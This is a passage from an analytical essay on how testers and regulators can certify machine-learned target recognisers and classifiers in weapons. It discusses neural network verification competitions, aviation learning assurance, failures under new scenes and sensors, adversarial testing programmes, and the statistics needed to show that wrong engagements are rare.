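1. Over that range, *h*₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does *h*₂. The output is therefore at least 0.6, which is too low for a proof.
2. The solver splits the range in two. For *s* from 0.8 to 1.0, *h*₁ is at least 0.3 and *h*₂ at least 0.5, so the output is at least 0.8.
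3. For *s* from 1.0 to 1.2 the two limits swap places and the output is again at least 0.8. The property holds for every value in the range.

The first attempt failed because it allowed both neurons to be at their lowest together, which cannot happen because their sum is always 1. The best solvers keep track of such relationships with straight-line formulas and split the problem only where those formulas are too loose. Each split can double the work, so on large networks a solver may run out of time.

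Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The organisers marked one of its results as incorrect. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude, came second. It settled 3,108 cases and had no incorrect results. These tools can have bugs, though, and the organisers marked 94 results from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a counterexample.

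The field is growing quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The networks in 2026 ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. For example, an image generator with up to 68 million parameters had only five inputs that could vary, while the main image classifiers had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and worked on pictures 32 or 64 pixels square.

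The researchers had to shrink the more realistic designs to make verification feasible. The competition's object detector, the entry most like a targeting camera, uses 52-pixel pictures and a much smaller network than the original. Its vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, have two or three layers and correctly classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures.

The solved share of 94 per cent also describes the competition's chosen cases, not the share of pictures on which a network is robust. That second figure is much lower, even for networks trained specifically to make proof easier. Ladner and colleagues give results for several of these, each on 10,000 test pictures:

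| Pictures | ε | Correctly classified | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A wider version of the network in the first row classified slightly more pictures correctly (85.4 per cent), but the solver could prove robustness for fewer of them (60.3 per cent). Accuracy also falls when the network must be robust to larger changes. At 8/255, only eight steps of brightness, the network misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered pictures.

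### What a proof leaves out

A local robustness proof helps against one kind of attack, in which an enemy makes tiny changes to a digital image to make the network mislabel it. It doesn't show that the original label was right. If the network labels an ambulance as a tank, a solver may well prove that it gives the same label to every nearby image.

Real scenes also change by far more than "nearby" allows. When a drone moves a metre or a cloud covers the sun, thousands of pixels change by much more than one step. One set of problems in the competition does use a physical change, the movement of a camera in a room, but its examples are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to verify that AI is "robust according to design requirements", but a programme could write a design requirement in terms of ε, prove that the system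 meets it, and still know very little about how the weapon would behave over a battlefield.

Proof is far more useful when each input is a measurement with a plain meaning. The competition's oldest example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an aircraft which way to turn. Its 45 networks each have 300 neurons and five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can therefore write real requirements of the form "if the other aircraft is within this range of distances, angles and speeds, the output must satisfy this condition". Solvers check ten such properties over whole regions of the input, not only around a few examples. Some of these checks originally took days, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

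A learned version of the missile classifier would be closer to ACAS Xu than to the tank detector. Engineers could require that it never label a track slower than 400 metres per second as a missile. This is easy to check for the four-weight model, because a weighted sum reaches its highest value at a corner of the permitted range, and three measurements give eight corners to calculate. The Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 was flying well below that speed, so this requirement would have covered it, provided that Patriot didn't also have to stop missiles that slow. But the proof would apply only to the speed the radar reported, which could differ from the aircraft's true speed.

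### How civil aviation is adapting

Aviation regulators have done the most to find a substitute for the missing specification. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee whose first task was to work out why the existing standards could not be relied on for machine learning. SAE International published the result in 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*.

EASA calls its approach "learning assurance". Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and works on data that was not used to train it. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side and tests checking each level back up the right. EASA has turned the V into a W, in which the upper part is the ordinary process and the added strokes cover data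 management, training and verification of the trained model.

According to the SAE and EUROCAE presentation, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A reviewer can determine whether the missile rule's code meets the requirement, but for a trained model the reviewer has to decide whether the measured error rate is low enough. That decision depends on how well the test data represent real use.

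Civil aviation grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning only in software graded C or below, and the draft standard also goes no higher than C. The draft standard covers only models that stop learning before they enter service.

A component whose mistake could launch a missile at an airliner would almost certainly fall into the top two grades. The comparison is inexact because armed forces accept risks that airlines do not, and because designers can put conventional safeguards such as runtime monitors around a learned part. But the civil authorities with the most detailed method for approving learned software are not yet willing to use it for tasks this dangerous.

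The rules are unfinished. SAE's first ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI in November 2025. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March and the agency had not yet responded in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate with no person present.

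### Written specifications fail too

Supporters of learned components can fairly object that the old method did not prevent the disasters of 2003 or 1988, since a correctly coded rule can still describe the world wrongly. A readable rule is also not always available. Engineers spent decades trying to write programs that recognise objects in pictures, and learned networks now do it far better. For a tank detector, the realistic alternative to a network is a much worse program or a tired analyst. An engineer's ability to explain each mistake is a weak reason to prefer a rule that mistakes more ambulances for tanks.

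Readability is also a matter of degree. Anyone could have read the line of Patriot code that caused the failure at Dhahran, but the Army learned of the problem from Israeli users' data. A large hand-written program may be readable line by line and still too complicated for one person to follow.

Even so, a written criterion has the further advantage that people who know nothing about software can criticise it before the weapon is used. A Tornado pilot who saw that Patriot treated a steep descent as a sign of a missile could have pointed out that pilots descend steeply into Ali Al Salem. A neural network contains no written criterion for the pilot to object to. The pilot could usefully ask whether the training data included such descents, but a yes would not show what the network had learned from them.

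Losing explicit criteria matters more after an accident. Once the British board knew which criteria the Tornado had met, it could tell that every friendly aircraft with a similar flight path and a silent transponder was in the same danger. Commanders could have changed the approach route that night. If a network had made the same mistake, investigators could have replayed the track to confirm the wrong label, then varied the speed and angle to map where the label changed. This is feasible when the input is three measurements but much harder when it is an image. Until they finished, commanders would have known that one Tornado had been misclassified, but not which other aircraft were at risk.

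## Do tests within an operating envelope predict behaviour in combat?

If engineers cannot compare a learned component with a written definition, tests have to supply most of the evidence for approving it. Testers then rely on the second assumption, that a weapon will behave in conditions between those tested much as it did in the tests, and that combat will fall inside the tested envelope. This is reasonable for a rocket motor or a radar, but much less so for a network that recognises targets in images. In an experiment published in November 2026, a network's accuracy fell from 97 per cent to 23 per cent when the same models of vehicle stood in different surroundings.

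### Choosing a few conditions out of many

Testers start by listing the factors that could change performance, such as range, weather, target type, enemy countermeasures and clutter (background objects that also return a signal). *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, adds the target's pose, objects that partly hide it and differences between sensors. Five factors with three settings each give 243 combinations, so a programme that can afford a dozen missile firings has to leave most of them untested.

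Statistical design helps testers choose. Suppose they want to know how far away a seeker can detect a target, and they run four trials (the figures are invented):

| Weather | Clutter | Target | Detection range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Low | Large | 20 km |
| Clear | High | Small | 11 km |
| Rain | Low | Small | 10 km |
| Rain | High | Large | 13 km |

The two trials in rain average 11.5 kilometres and the two in clear weather 15.5, so rain reduces the range by 4 kilometres. Each pair includes one trial with high clutter and one with a small target, so those effects cancel out. By the same calculation, high clutter reduces the range by 3 kilometres and a small target by 6. The testers can predict a range of 7 kilometres for a small target in rain and high clutter, a combination they never tried.

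The prediction works only if the effects are additive. If rain makes the effect of clutter much worse, testers cannot detect this from four trials. They can look for such interactions with combinatorial testing, which chooses cases so that, for example, every pair of settings occurs together at least once. The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) lists this among its recommended methods.

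Physics gives testers a reason to trust the gaps between trials. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of range, so an aircraft at 60 kilometres returns about a fifth as much power as it does at 40. Even without an exact formula, a limit on how fast performance can change is useful. Suppose an interceptor misses by 3 metres at a range of 20 kilometres and by 4 metres at 30, and engineers know that the miss distance cannot change by more than 0.5 metres per kilometre. The worst possible miss between the two tests is then

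(3 + 4)/2 + (0.5 × 10)/2 = 6 metres

If the warhead works at 6 metres, two tests cover the whole interval. The calculation depends on knowing the 0.5.

### Written rules with sudden jumps

Rule-based software already breaks this pattern. The invented missile rule changes its answer abruptly at 1,000 metres per second, so no limit on the rate of change applies there. But testers can read the threshold in the rule and check both sides of it. The rule's three thresholds divide all possible tracks into eight regions, and only one region produces the label "missile".

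The abrupt tracking failure at Dhahran was harder to anticipate. It came from a clock error that grew smoothly with running time, which the designers had little reason to treat as a factor because they expected short runs. A test plan can miss an important condition even when every line of the software is readable.

The Patriot misclassifications of 2003 are different, because operational tests had already shown that they could happen.

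### More inputs than factors

A learned component can be easy to test in this way. If a network classifies tracks from speed, height and angle alone, a computer can try 100 values of each, a million combinations in all, and map where the label changes. Radar errors aside, the map would show almost everything about how the network behaves.

Two real pictures can match on every factor in the test plan and still differ in whatever the network uses to tell targets apart. This is a more serious difficulty than the number of possible pictures. If each pixel is either black or white, a picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 inputs and there are 2^16,384 possible pictures, a number with more than 4,900 digits. That figure exaggerates the problem, because most of these pictures are visual noise that no camera will ever record.

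*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, acknowledges that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively. According to the department's operational test manual, AI models often depend heavily on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate.

In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) of the German Aerospace Center trained networks to find drones in infrared video. Some of the recordings had text from the camera's display printed over the picture, and one network reported drones where there were only letters. In another sequence, the camera automatically adjusted its contrast, and the network lost a drone that was still plainly visible. Few planners would think to list display text as a battlefield condition. A sudden loss like the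 second also gives the tester no figure comparable to the 0.5 metres per kilometre.

### New surroundings

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses echoes that a moving aircraft collects to image the ground, day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested SAR recognition mainly on MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles. Neural networks now classify about 99 per cent of its test images correctly.

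Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicles in radar images and trained a network on the remaining background, a strip 16 pixels wide around the edge. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, evidently because the background differed between vehicle types. Other researchers had warned of this in 2004 and 2005, when they found that several recognition methods older than today's networks exploited the same background.

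Shaya then turned to a larger dataset, which *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced partly so that researchers could study changes of scene and sensor. It contains 40 models of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained networks on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them at a factory, in a town and in woodland. Separate networks received the whole picture, only the vehicle, or only the background:

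| Input to the network | Accuracy on held-out images from the training scenes | Accuracy in the new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Background cues that worked in the training scenes misled the network in other scenes, but removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points the network had lost. Most of the loss must have other causes. One is probably that nearby objects change the image of the vehicle itself, by hiding part of it or mixing their echoes with its own.

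This was a deliberately hard test, since the networks were trained on open scenes and tested on cluttered ones. Telling apart 40 models of car, van and lorry is also harder than telling a tank from a bus. When Shaya trained on a mixture of all five scenes, accuracy on held-out images was 91 per cent, so the network could classify vehicles in cluttered scenes if its training data included such scenes. But a tester who had only the first column of the table would have had no warning of the results in the second.

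Using a network with broader training did not solve the problem. SARATR-X's developers had first trained it on about 180,000 radar images. After Shaya adapted it to the task, it scored 16.8 per cent in the new scenes.

### Between two tested angles

Shaya also ran an experiment that comes close to testing the envelope assumption directly. The dataset has images taken at depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed, varied the angles they came from, and tested each network at the angles left out. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Networks trained at one angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on held-out images from that angle.

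One network was trained on images from 15 and 60 degrees, the two ends of the range. It scored about 73 per cent on held-out images from those angles, but 58 per cent at 30 degrees and 57 per cent at 45. A tester who measured both ends and assumed similar performance between them would have been wrong by about 15 points. The drop was smaller when the training angles were closer together. A network trained at 30 and 60 degrees scored 76.5 per cent at those angles and 71.3 per cent at 45. Shaya used only 230 training images per vehicle, and more images at each angle might narrow these gaps.

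Performance dipped between the angles in the training data, so testers need to know what those angles were. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires test plans to describe how the training data relate to the test data, including how well they cover the expected conditions.

Leaving some vehicles out of part of the training data caused another problem. In one version, the network trained on all 40 vehicles at 15 degrees but on only 30 of them at 60 degrees. In tests at 60 degrees, it identified those 30 correctly 69 per cent of the time and the other ten 9 per cent of the time. It labelled about nine in ten images of the other ten as one of the 30. An average over all 40 would be about 54 per cent, which would not show this difference. If the 30 had been enemy vehicles and the ten an ally's, the network would have labelled most images of the ally's vehicles as enemy ones.

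### New cameras and backgrounds

A change of camera can affect a drone detector as much as a change of place. Lenhard and colleagues used recordings of the same drone flights from two infrared cameras, one made by FLIR and the other by InfraTec. They trained detectors on flights at a harbour and tested them on flights at a university campus. They scored each detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of drones found with the share of detections that are real.

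On InfraTec video, the detector trained with the InfraTec camera scored 0.690 and the one trained with the FLIR camera scored 0.459. On FLIR video, the two were almost equal, with the InfraTec detector scoring 0.614 and the FLIR detector 0.625. A tester who had tried only the InfraTec detector on FLIR video might have concluded that changing cameras was harmless. The cameras also had different viewpoints, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the camera.

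Even with the same camera, the background made a large difference. On the biggest collection, a detector missed 12 per cent of drones against water and 22 per cent against sky, but 64 per cent against buildings and 68 per cent in urban areas. Lack of training data doesn't explain the result for buildings, which were the background in 43 per cent of the training images. The detector also missed 65 per cent of drones that were about as warm as their surroundings, compared with 38 per cent of the others. A navy that tested this detector at sea would get good results but learn very little about how well it would detect drones near a base in a town.

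Varied training data can matter more than training data from the right place. Detectors that Lenhard and colleagues trained on two unrelated collections scored 0.732 and 0.746 on the campus flights, while the one trained on the matching harbour flights scored 0.685, although it placed its boxes more exactly around the drones. But one of the two outside detectors scored only 0.010 on a collection that used false colour, where a detector trained on similar images scored 0.418.

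Changes of season may be less damaging, at least for some sensors. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) compared a network's internal representations of drone recordings. Recordings from different microphones formed separate groups. The drone sounds showed little sign of a seasonal shift, although the background noise did change.

### A test on military vehicles

Most public data show civilian vehicles and small drones, so the same thing may not happen with military targets. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on images of tanks, other vehicles and people in France and Norway. The team came from European defence companies and research institutes. Their dataset is private, so none of the detectors could have been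 trained on it.

The best detector had an average precision of 29.3 per cent. Further training on drone footage of Chinese towns changed its performance unevenly across the envelope. Its score on images from the air rose from 18.7 to 25.8 per cent, but its score on images from the ground fell from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is still crucial. The detectors' low scores make this plausible, but the researchers did not train a detector on military data for comparison. The scoring was also strict, because a detector could lose marks for drawing a box around a tank that left out the gun barrel.

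The researchers acknowledge another limitation of the test design. All the aerial images came from France and all the ground images came from Norway, so a difference between the two sets could be due to the viewpoint, the place or the snow. The four invented trials avoided this by mixing the settings, which is much harder to do in real tests at two military sites.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

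Unlike weather, an enemy looks for a weapon's weak points. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires tests to provide sufficient confidence that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It lists jamming, decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure, so a weapon that an enemy tricks counts as having failed.

The Department of Defense's original 2012 wording was stricter. It required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons functioned against adaptive adversaries, and it did not limit which countermeasures counted. In a CNAS (2023) commentary, Paul Scharre called the change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. No test programme could have met the old requirement, because nobody can try every countermeasure an enemy might invent. The new wording is more realistic, provided that somebody knows which countermeasures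 are practicable.

The manual requires live-fire testing of learned components to cover several kinds of attack. In evasion, the enemy alters what the sensor picks up so that the model gives a wrong answer. In data poisoning, the enemy tampers with the data used to develop the model. Other attacks involve querying the model or extracting information from it.

Deception is the hardest kind of distribution shift because an average score offers so little protection against it. Suppose a recogniser is right in 95 per cent of conditions. If the conditions arise by chance, it fails one time in 20. If an enemy can try 20 unrelated disguises and see the results, the chance that at least one works is

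1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The enemy can then use the successful disguise against every weapon with the same model. Written rules are also vulnerable. An enemy who learned that a rule excluded anything slower than 1,000 metres per second could attack with something slower. But the defender can read the same rule and anticipate the attack.

Researchers have repeatedly fooled models in the physical world. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, cited an altered stop sign that a model classified as a speed limit sign, although any person would have recognised it. *SABER*, DARPA's page for a current programme, says that most experiments took place under "relatively pristine control", that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and that the risk to battlefield systems is still largely unknown. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*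 (2025), researchers in many of the experiments controlled the data and had access to the inside of the model, which an enemy might not have.

Radar research has the same limitation. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes a physical attack on SAR recognition, but its evaluation uses MSTAR images from the 1990s instead of a real radar. Shaya's experiment also showed that networks can do well on MSTAR without the vehicle in the image, so an attack's success or failure on MSTAR might not predict how well it works against a network that relies on the vehicle itself.

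DARPA started a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019 because existing defences worked only against the particular attacks their designers had in mind. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme aimed for defences against broad categories of attack and measured them in realistic scenarios instead of by simple scores. It also produced a public set of images for testing how well physical patterns fool object detectors. A DARPA official told DefenseScoop (2024) that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. A good defence in GARD's test scenarios is encouraging, but DARPA later started SABER because it could not say how fielded systems would cope.

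SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a 24-month programme in which a team playing the enemy attacks existing military systems in repeated exercises. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme manager's presentation to bidders, sets out two series. In the first, the attackers try to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle. In the second, they try to make a drone fail its reconnaissance or strike mission. The programme rates the attackers as follows:

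*R* = 1 / (θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, measured on a common scale, and the three weights add up to 1. If a vehicle normally averages 10 kilometres per hour but averages 4 under attack, *P* is 0.4. With *T* and *C* both at 0.5 and equal weights, *R* is about 2.1. The attackers aim to raise *R* by 40 per cent over four experiments, and DARPA treats 1/*R* as a rough measure of the security risk.

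Including time and cost is sensible because it lets testers judge which countermeasures are "practicable". But neither series has a separate measure for attacks on the wrong target. A drone that strikes nothing and one that strikes an ambulance could both count as one failed mission, although the difference between them matters most for certification.

### The case for testing on many more examples

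Supporters of learned systems can reply that an image recogniser can be tested far more times than a missile. A computer can run a recogniser on 70,000 pictures overnight and repeat the test for every new version, whereas nobody can fire 70,000 interceptors. CNAS adds that testing uncrewed systems puts fewer human lives at risk, and recommends that the Pentagon adapt its safety rules to make testing more efficient.

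This is a real advantage, and it makes many of the failures above easy to find. Anyone with labelled pictures from a factory could have discovered the drop to 23 per cent in an afternoon. The number of pictures is a poor guide to the variety of conditions, however. The largest drone test that Lenhard and colleagues ran contained 70,214 frames, but these came from 60 recordings at 25 frames per second, so most frames were almost identical to the ones before and after. For the effect of a new background, the test is closer to 60 examples than to 70,000. (How many independent trials are enough is a separate problem, and a harder one for rare errors.)

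Developers can also generate images of conditions missing from their data. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used generative AI to make labelled pictures in the style of a new region. Detectors trained with these pictures performed 4 to 23 per cent better than detectors trained only on the original region. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) uses generated images for testing. In ordinary image collections, place, time and other factors vary together, whereas a generator can in principle change one and hold the rest constant. Both methods require somebody to have thought of the condition beforehand.

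The other part of the reply is that learned recognisers may tolerate varied conditions better than hand-written rules. This is probably true for pictures, since hand-written recognition programs were much worse to begin with. The two outside detectors that beat the local one also show that learned systems can transfer well. But none of these experiments compared a learned recogniser with a hand-written one under the same change in conditions. They provide no evidence either way for simple measurements such as speed and height, where a hand-written rule is a realistic alternative.

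For a buyer, the choice of training data seems to matter more than the choice of network. On the largest drone collection, average precision ranged from 0.648 to 0.759 across seven network designs. When Lenhard and colleagues kept one design and changed the training data, it ranged from 0.131 to 0.747.

### What a tester can still claim

A tester can make a useful claim about a learned recogniser if the claim is narrow enough. For the drone detector, a tester could report that this version, with these cameras, found 88 per cent of drones against water, 78 per cent against sky and 36 per cent against buildings, in recordings not used in its training. Someone deciding where to use the detector can act on that. A single average for the whole envelope would be much less helpful, and would change if the test included more pictures of the sea.

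How far the claim extends depends on how testers divide the data. Setting aside random pictures shows only how the network performs on more pictures from the same places, so testers have to set aside whole places, cameras and days to learn something about new ones. Shaya also recommends training one network on backgrounds alone and another on targets alone, which would reveal many accidental cues with only two extra training runs. The Department of Defense manual suggests measuring how closely the test data resemble both the training data and the expected operating environment. It also requires testers to justify their conclusions across the whole operating space, but for an image recogniser they can rarely use physics to infer what happens between widely spaced tests.

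Claims about how well a weapon resists enemy deception have to be narrower still. A tester can report which kinds of deception a skilled team tried, how long the team worked, what it knew about the model and how often it succeeded. These results are evidence of how the weapon would perform against an enemy with similar skill and access, but not against one who has captured the weapon and studied it for a year.

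The operating envelope of a learned recogniser therefore has to include places, backgrounds and cameras as well as ranges and weather. This is a problem because armed forces often fight in places they did not plan for. The Navy designed many of its identification tools for the open ocean and then sent the Vincennes to the crowded Persian Gulf. Engineers can calculate much of how such a move affects a radar's range, but to learn how it affects an image recogniser, they generally have to collect images in the new place and repeat the test. Until they do, the commander has only test results from other places.

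## How many tests would show that wrong engagements are rare?

The third assumption behind certification is that testers can run enough trials to show that wrong engagements are rare. A weapon can do well everywhere it is tested and still make mistakes too rare to show up in the trials. The number of trials needed is usually far more than a live-fire programme can afford. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon would attack fewer than one in 1,000 friendly aircraft, testers need 2,995 trials without an error.

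### Counting clean trials

Let *p* be the unknown chance of an error in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A weapon that errs one time in ten would get through ten trials cleanly about 35 per cent of the time, so a clean record in ten trials is weak evidence of anything better. Testers want *n* to be large enough that a weapon at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

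(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Because ln(0.05) is approximately −3, the number of tests needed is close to 3/*p*. The same reasoning applies outside weapons testing. *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), from the standards body ASTM, covers the same situation, and the documentation for the Python library `reliability` gives 2,995 as the number of items a factory must test to show that 99.9 per cent of a batch will last its planned life.

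A single error during the test raises the number of trials needed to show an error rate below one in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740. Even a weapon that errs on average once in 10,000 trials, a tenth of the permitted rate, would make at least one error in 26 per cent of 2,995-trial tests.

Defence programmes often accept less certainty about breakdowns. STAT T&E COE (2013), a centre that advises them on test statistics, gives the example of a drone that must average 100 hours between failures. Under the "three times rule", testers fly it for 300 hours and pass it if it fails no more than once, which gives 80 per cent confidence. A drone that only just averaged 100 hours would pass one time in five. That level of confidence may be acceptable for faults that only require a repair, but it is low for faults that kill a friendly crew.

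Live firings are far too few to reach these numbers. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, the Army conducted four Patriot flight tests in fiscal 2016 and two more of a related system that used Patriot interceptors. Six trials without an error would rule out only error rates above 39 per cent. Live firings also mostly show whether the weapon hits what it should. To learn about wrong engagements, testers have to show it friendly aircraft and see whether it holds its fire. Those trials use up no missiles, so testers can run many more of them.

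### What the 2003 record can show

By Hawley's count, two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in 2003 were against friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying error rate is wide, from 2 to 52 per cent. At the lower limit, two or more errors in 11 engagements would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, and at the upper limit, two or fewer would be equally unlikely. The interval assumes that all 11 engagements carried the same risk, but commanders changed the firing procedures after the first shootdown.

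Counting per flight gives a much lower rate. Two losses in 41,000 flights imply a rate between one in 170,000 and one in 5,700. At the observed rate of about one in 20,000, a test with 2,995 randomly chosen friendly flights would have had an 86 per cent chance of finding no losses.

But some of those flights were more dangerous than others. A tester who had flown a jet with a silent transponder steeply towards a battery might have found the Tornado's problem in a handful of trials. A few well-chosen trials can reveal more than thousands of random ones, if testers know which cases to choose.

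### Rare errors in a large campaign

The Defense Science Board put the number of times Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft "in the millions". Multiplying 41,000 flights by about 60 units gives 2.46 million. This product is a rough estimate because many flights never came near some units, and others may have passed the same unit repeatedly.

If the chance of a wrong engagement were one in a million per observation, the expected number over the campaign would be 2.46, and the chance of at least one would be

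1 − *e*^(−2.46) ≈ 0.91

To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the error rate would have to be under one in 48 million. Showing this by testing would take about 144 million trials without an error, 58 times the number of observations in the war.

Engineers normally reach such rates by combining safeguards. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 1,000, the IFF system misses one in 100, and the crew fails to stop one wrong shot in ten. If these failures are independent, all three happen for one friendly aircraft in a million, and testers can check each safeguard with thousands of trials or fewer. But the failures may not be independent. For an aircraft whose IFF has lost power, the chance of a wrong engagement is one in 10,000, and it would be higher if the crew also tended to believe the classifier.

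Commanders can also reduce the number of opportunities for a mistake. The board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, which would help even without changes to the software.

### When almost every aircraft is friendly

Exposure also affects how far a crew can believe an alarm. Let *F* be the share of friendly tracks that a classifier calls hostile, *D* the share of hostile tracks it detects, and *R* the number of friendly tracks for each hostile one. Then

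share of "hostile" calls that are wrong = *RF* / (*RF* + *D*)

A classifier with a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would be wrong in about half of its "hostile" calls if there were 1,000 friendly tracks for each hostile one. Out of 1,000 hostile tracks and a million friendly ones, it would correctly flag 990 hostile tracks and wrongly flag 1,000 friendly ones. At the ratio of 4,000 to one that the board gave for Iraq, 80 per cent of its "hostile" calls would be wrong.

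A test set with equal numbers of friendly and hostile tracks would hide this problem. The same classifier would flag 990 of 1,000 hostile tracks and one of 1,000 friendly tracks, so 99.9 per cent of its alarms would be right. Developers often balance their data because it helps training, so a buyer needs to ask for the false alarm rate and use it to calculate the share of alarms that would be right at the ratio expected in combat. With 1,000 friendly tracks for every hostile one, making 99 per cent of alarms correct would require a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000. Showing that would take about 300,000 friendly tracks with no false alarms.

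### Why 3,000 pictures may count as 98

Testing software on three hundred thousand tracks or pictures may be feasible, but the zero-failure rule applies only to independent trials, and consecutive frames of a video are far from independent.

Statisticians correct for this with a design effect. For *m* frames from each flight and a correlation *ρ* between results on the same flight,

effective number of trials = total frames / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

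With 3,000 frames from 30 flights, *m* is 100. If *ρ* is 0.3 (an invented but moderate value), the result is

3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 98

If the network made no errors, a tester who treated the frames as independent would report an error rate below 0.1 per cent. With 98 effective trials, the tester could report only a rate below 3 per cent, a limit 30 times higher. Filming each flight for longer would barely help, because ten times as many frames from the same 30 flights would raise the effective number only from 98 to 100. Reaching 2,995 effective trials at 100 frames per flight would take about 920 flights. By the same formula, the drone test with 70,214 frames from 60 recordings would count as about 200 independent trials.

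The correction is approximate, and a test with no errors provides no data on how strongly errors cluster. A more cautious tester would treat each flight as a single trial. Thirty flights without an error show only that fewer than about one flight in ten would contain one.

### How engineers used to fill the gap

Small samples limited weapons testing long before machine learning. DOT&E lists range safety, security, cost and logistics as the constraints on live tests. But engineers relied on more than counts of hits and misses. By the zero-failure rule, 12 hits in 12 test firings of an interceptor rule out only failure rates above 22 per cent. If a simulation based on the laws of flight had also predicted each miss distance to within half a metre, the engineers could trust the interceptor much more than the count alone would justify.

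Pentagon policy allows this kind of reasoning within limits. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which covers simulation in operational and live-fire testing, lets testers use physical law to extend live results to conditions without live data, if they understand the simulation's limitations and quantify the uncertainty. It forbids validating a simulation with the data used to build it. Without live data, officials may be unable to accredit a simulation (approve it for a particular use). The manual also distinguishes random error, which shrinks with more samples, from systematic error, which does not. If a simulator models radar noise incorrectly, for example, running it a million times will not correct the resulting error.

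Testers could also use readable criteria to decide where to look for rare errors. A learned image recogniser has no such criteria, and no physical law predicts its outputs, so testers have to rely much more on counting test outcomes, the method that needs the most data.

The older approach also had flaws. In one Patriot flight test described by DOT&E, both interceptors missed because of an error in a new process for updating the missile software. Laboratory runs before the flight had used a different update process and did not find the error. Testers also judged a simulation of a Patriot battalion too immature for operational testing. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 assessment, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, still listed the lack of an accredited Patriot model among the significant gaps. The Missile Defense Agency had also withdrawn funding from a digital simulation of the whole missile defence system.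 According to DOT&E, without that simulation nobody can fully assess how well the system works.

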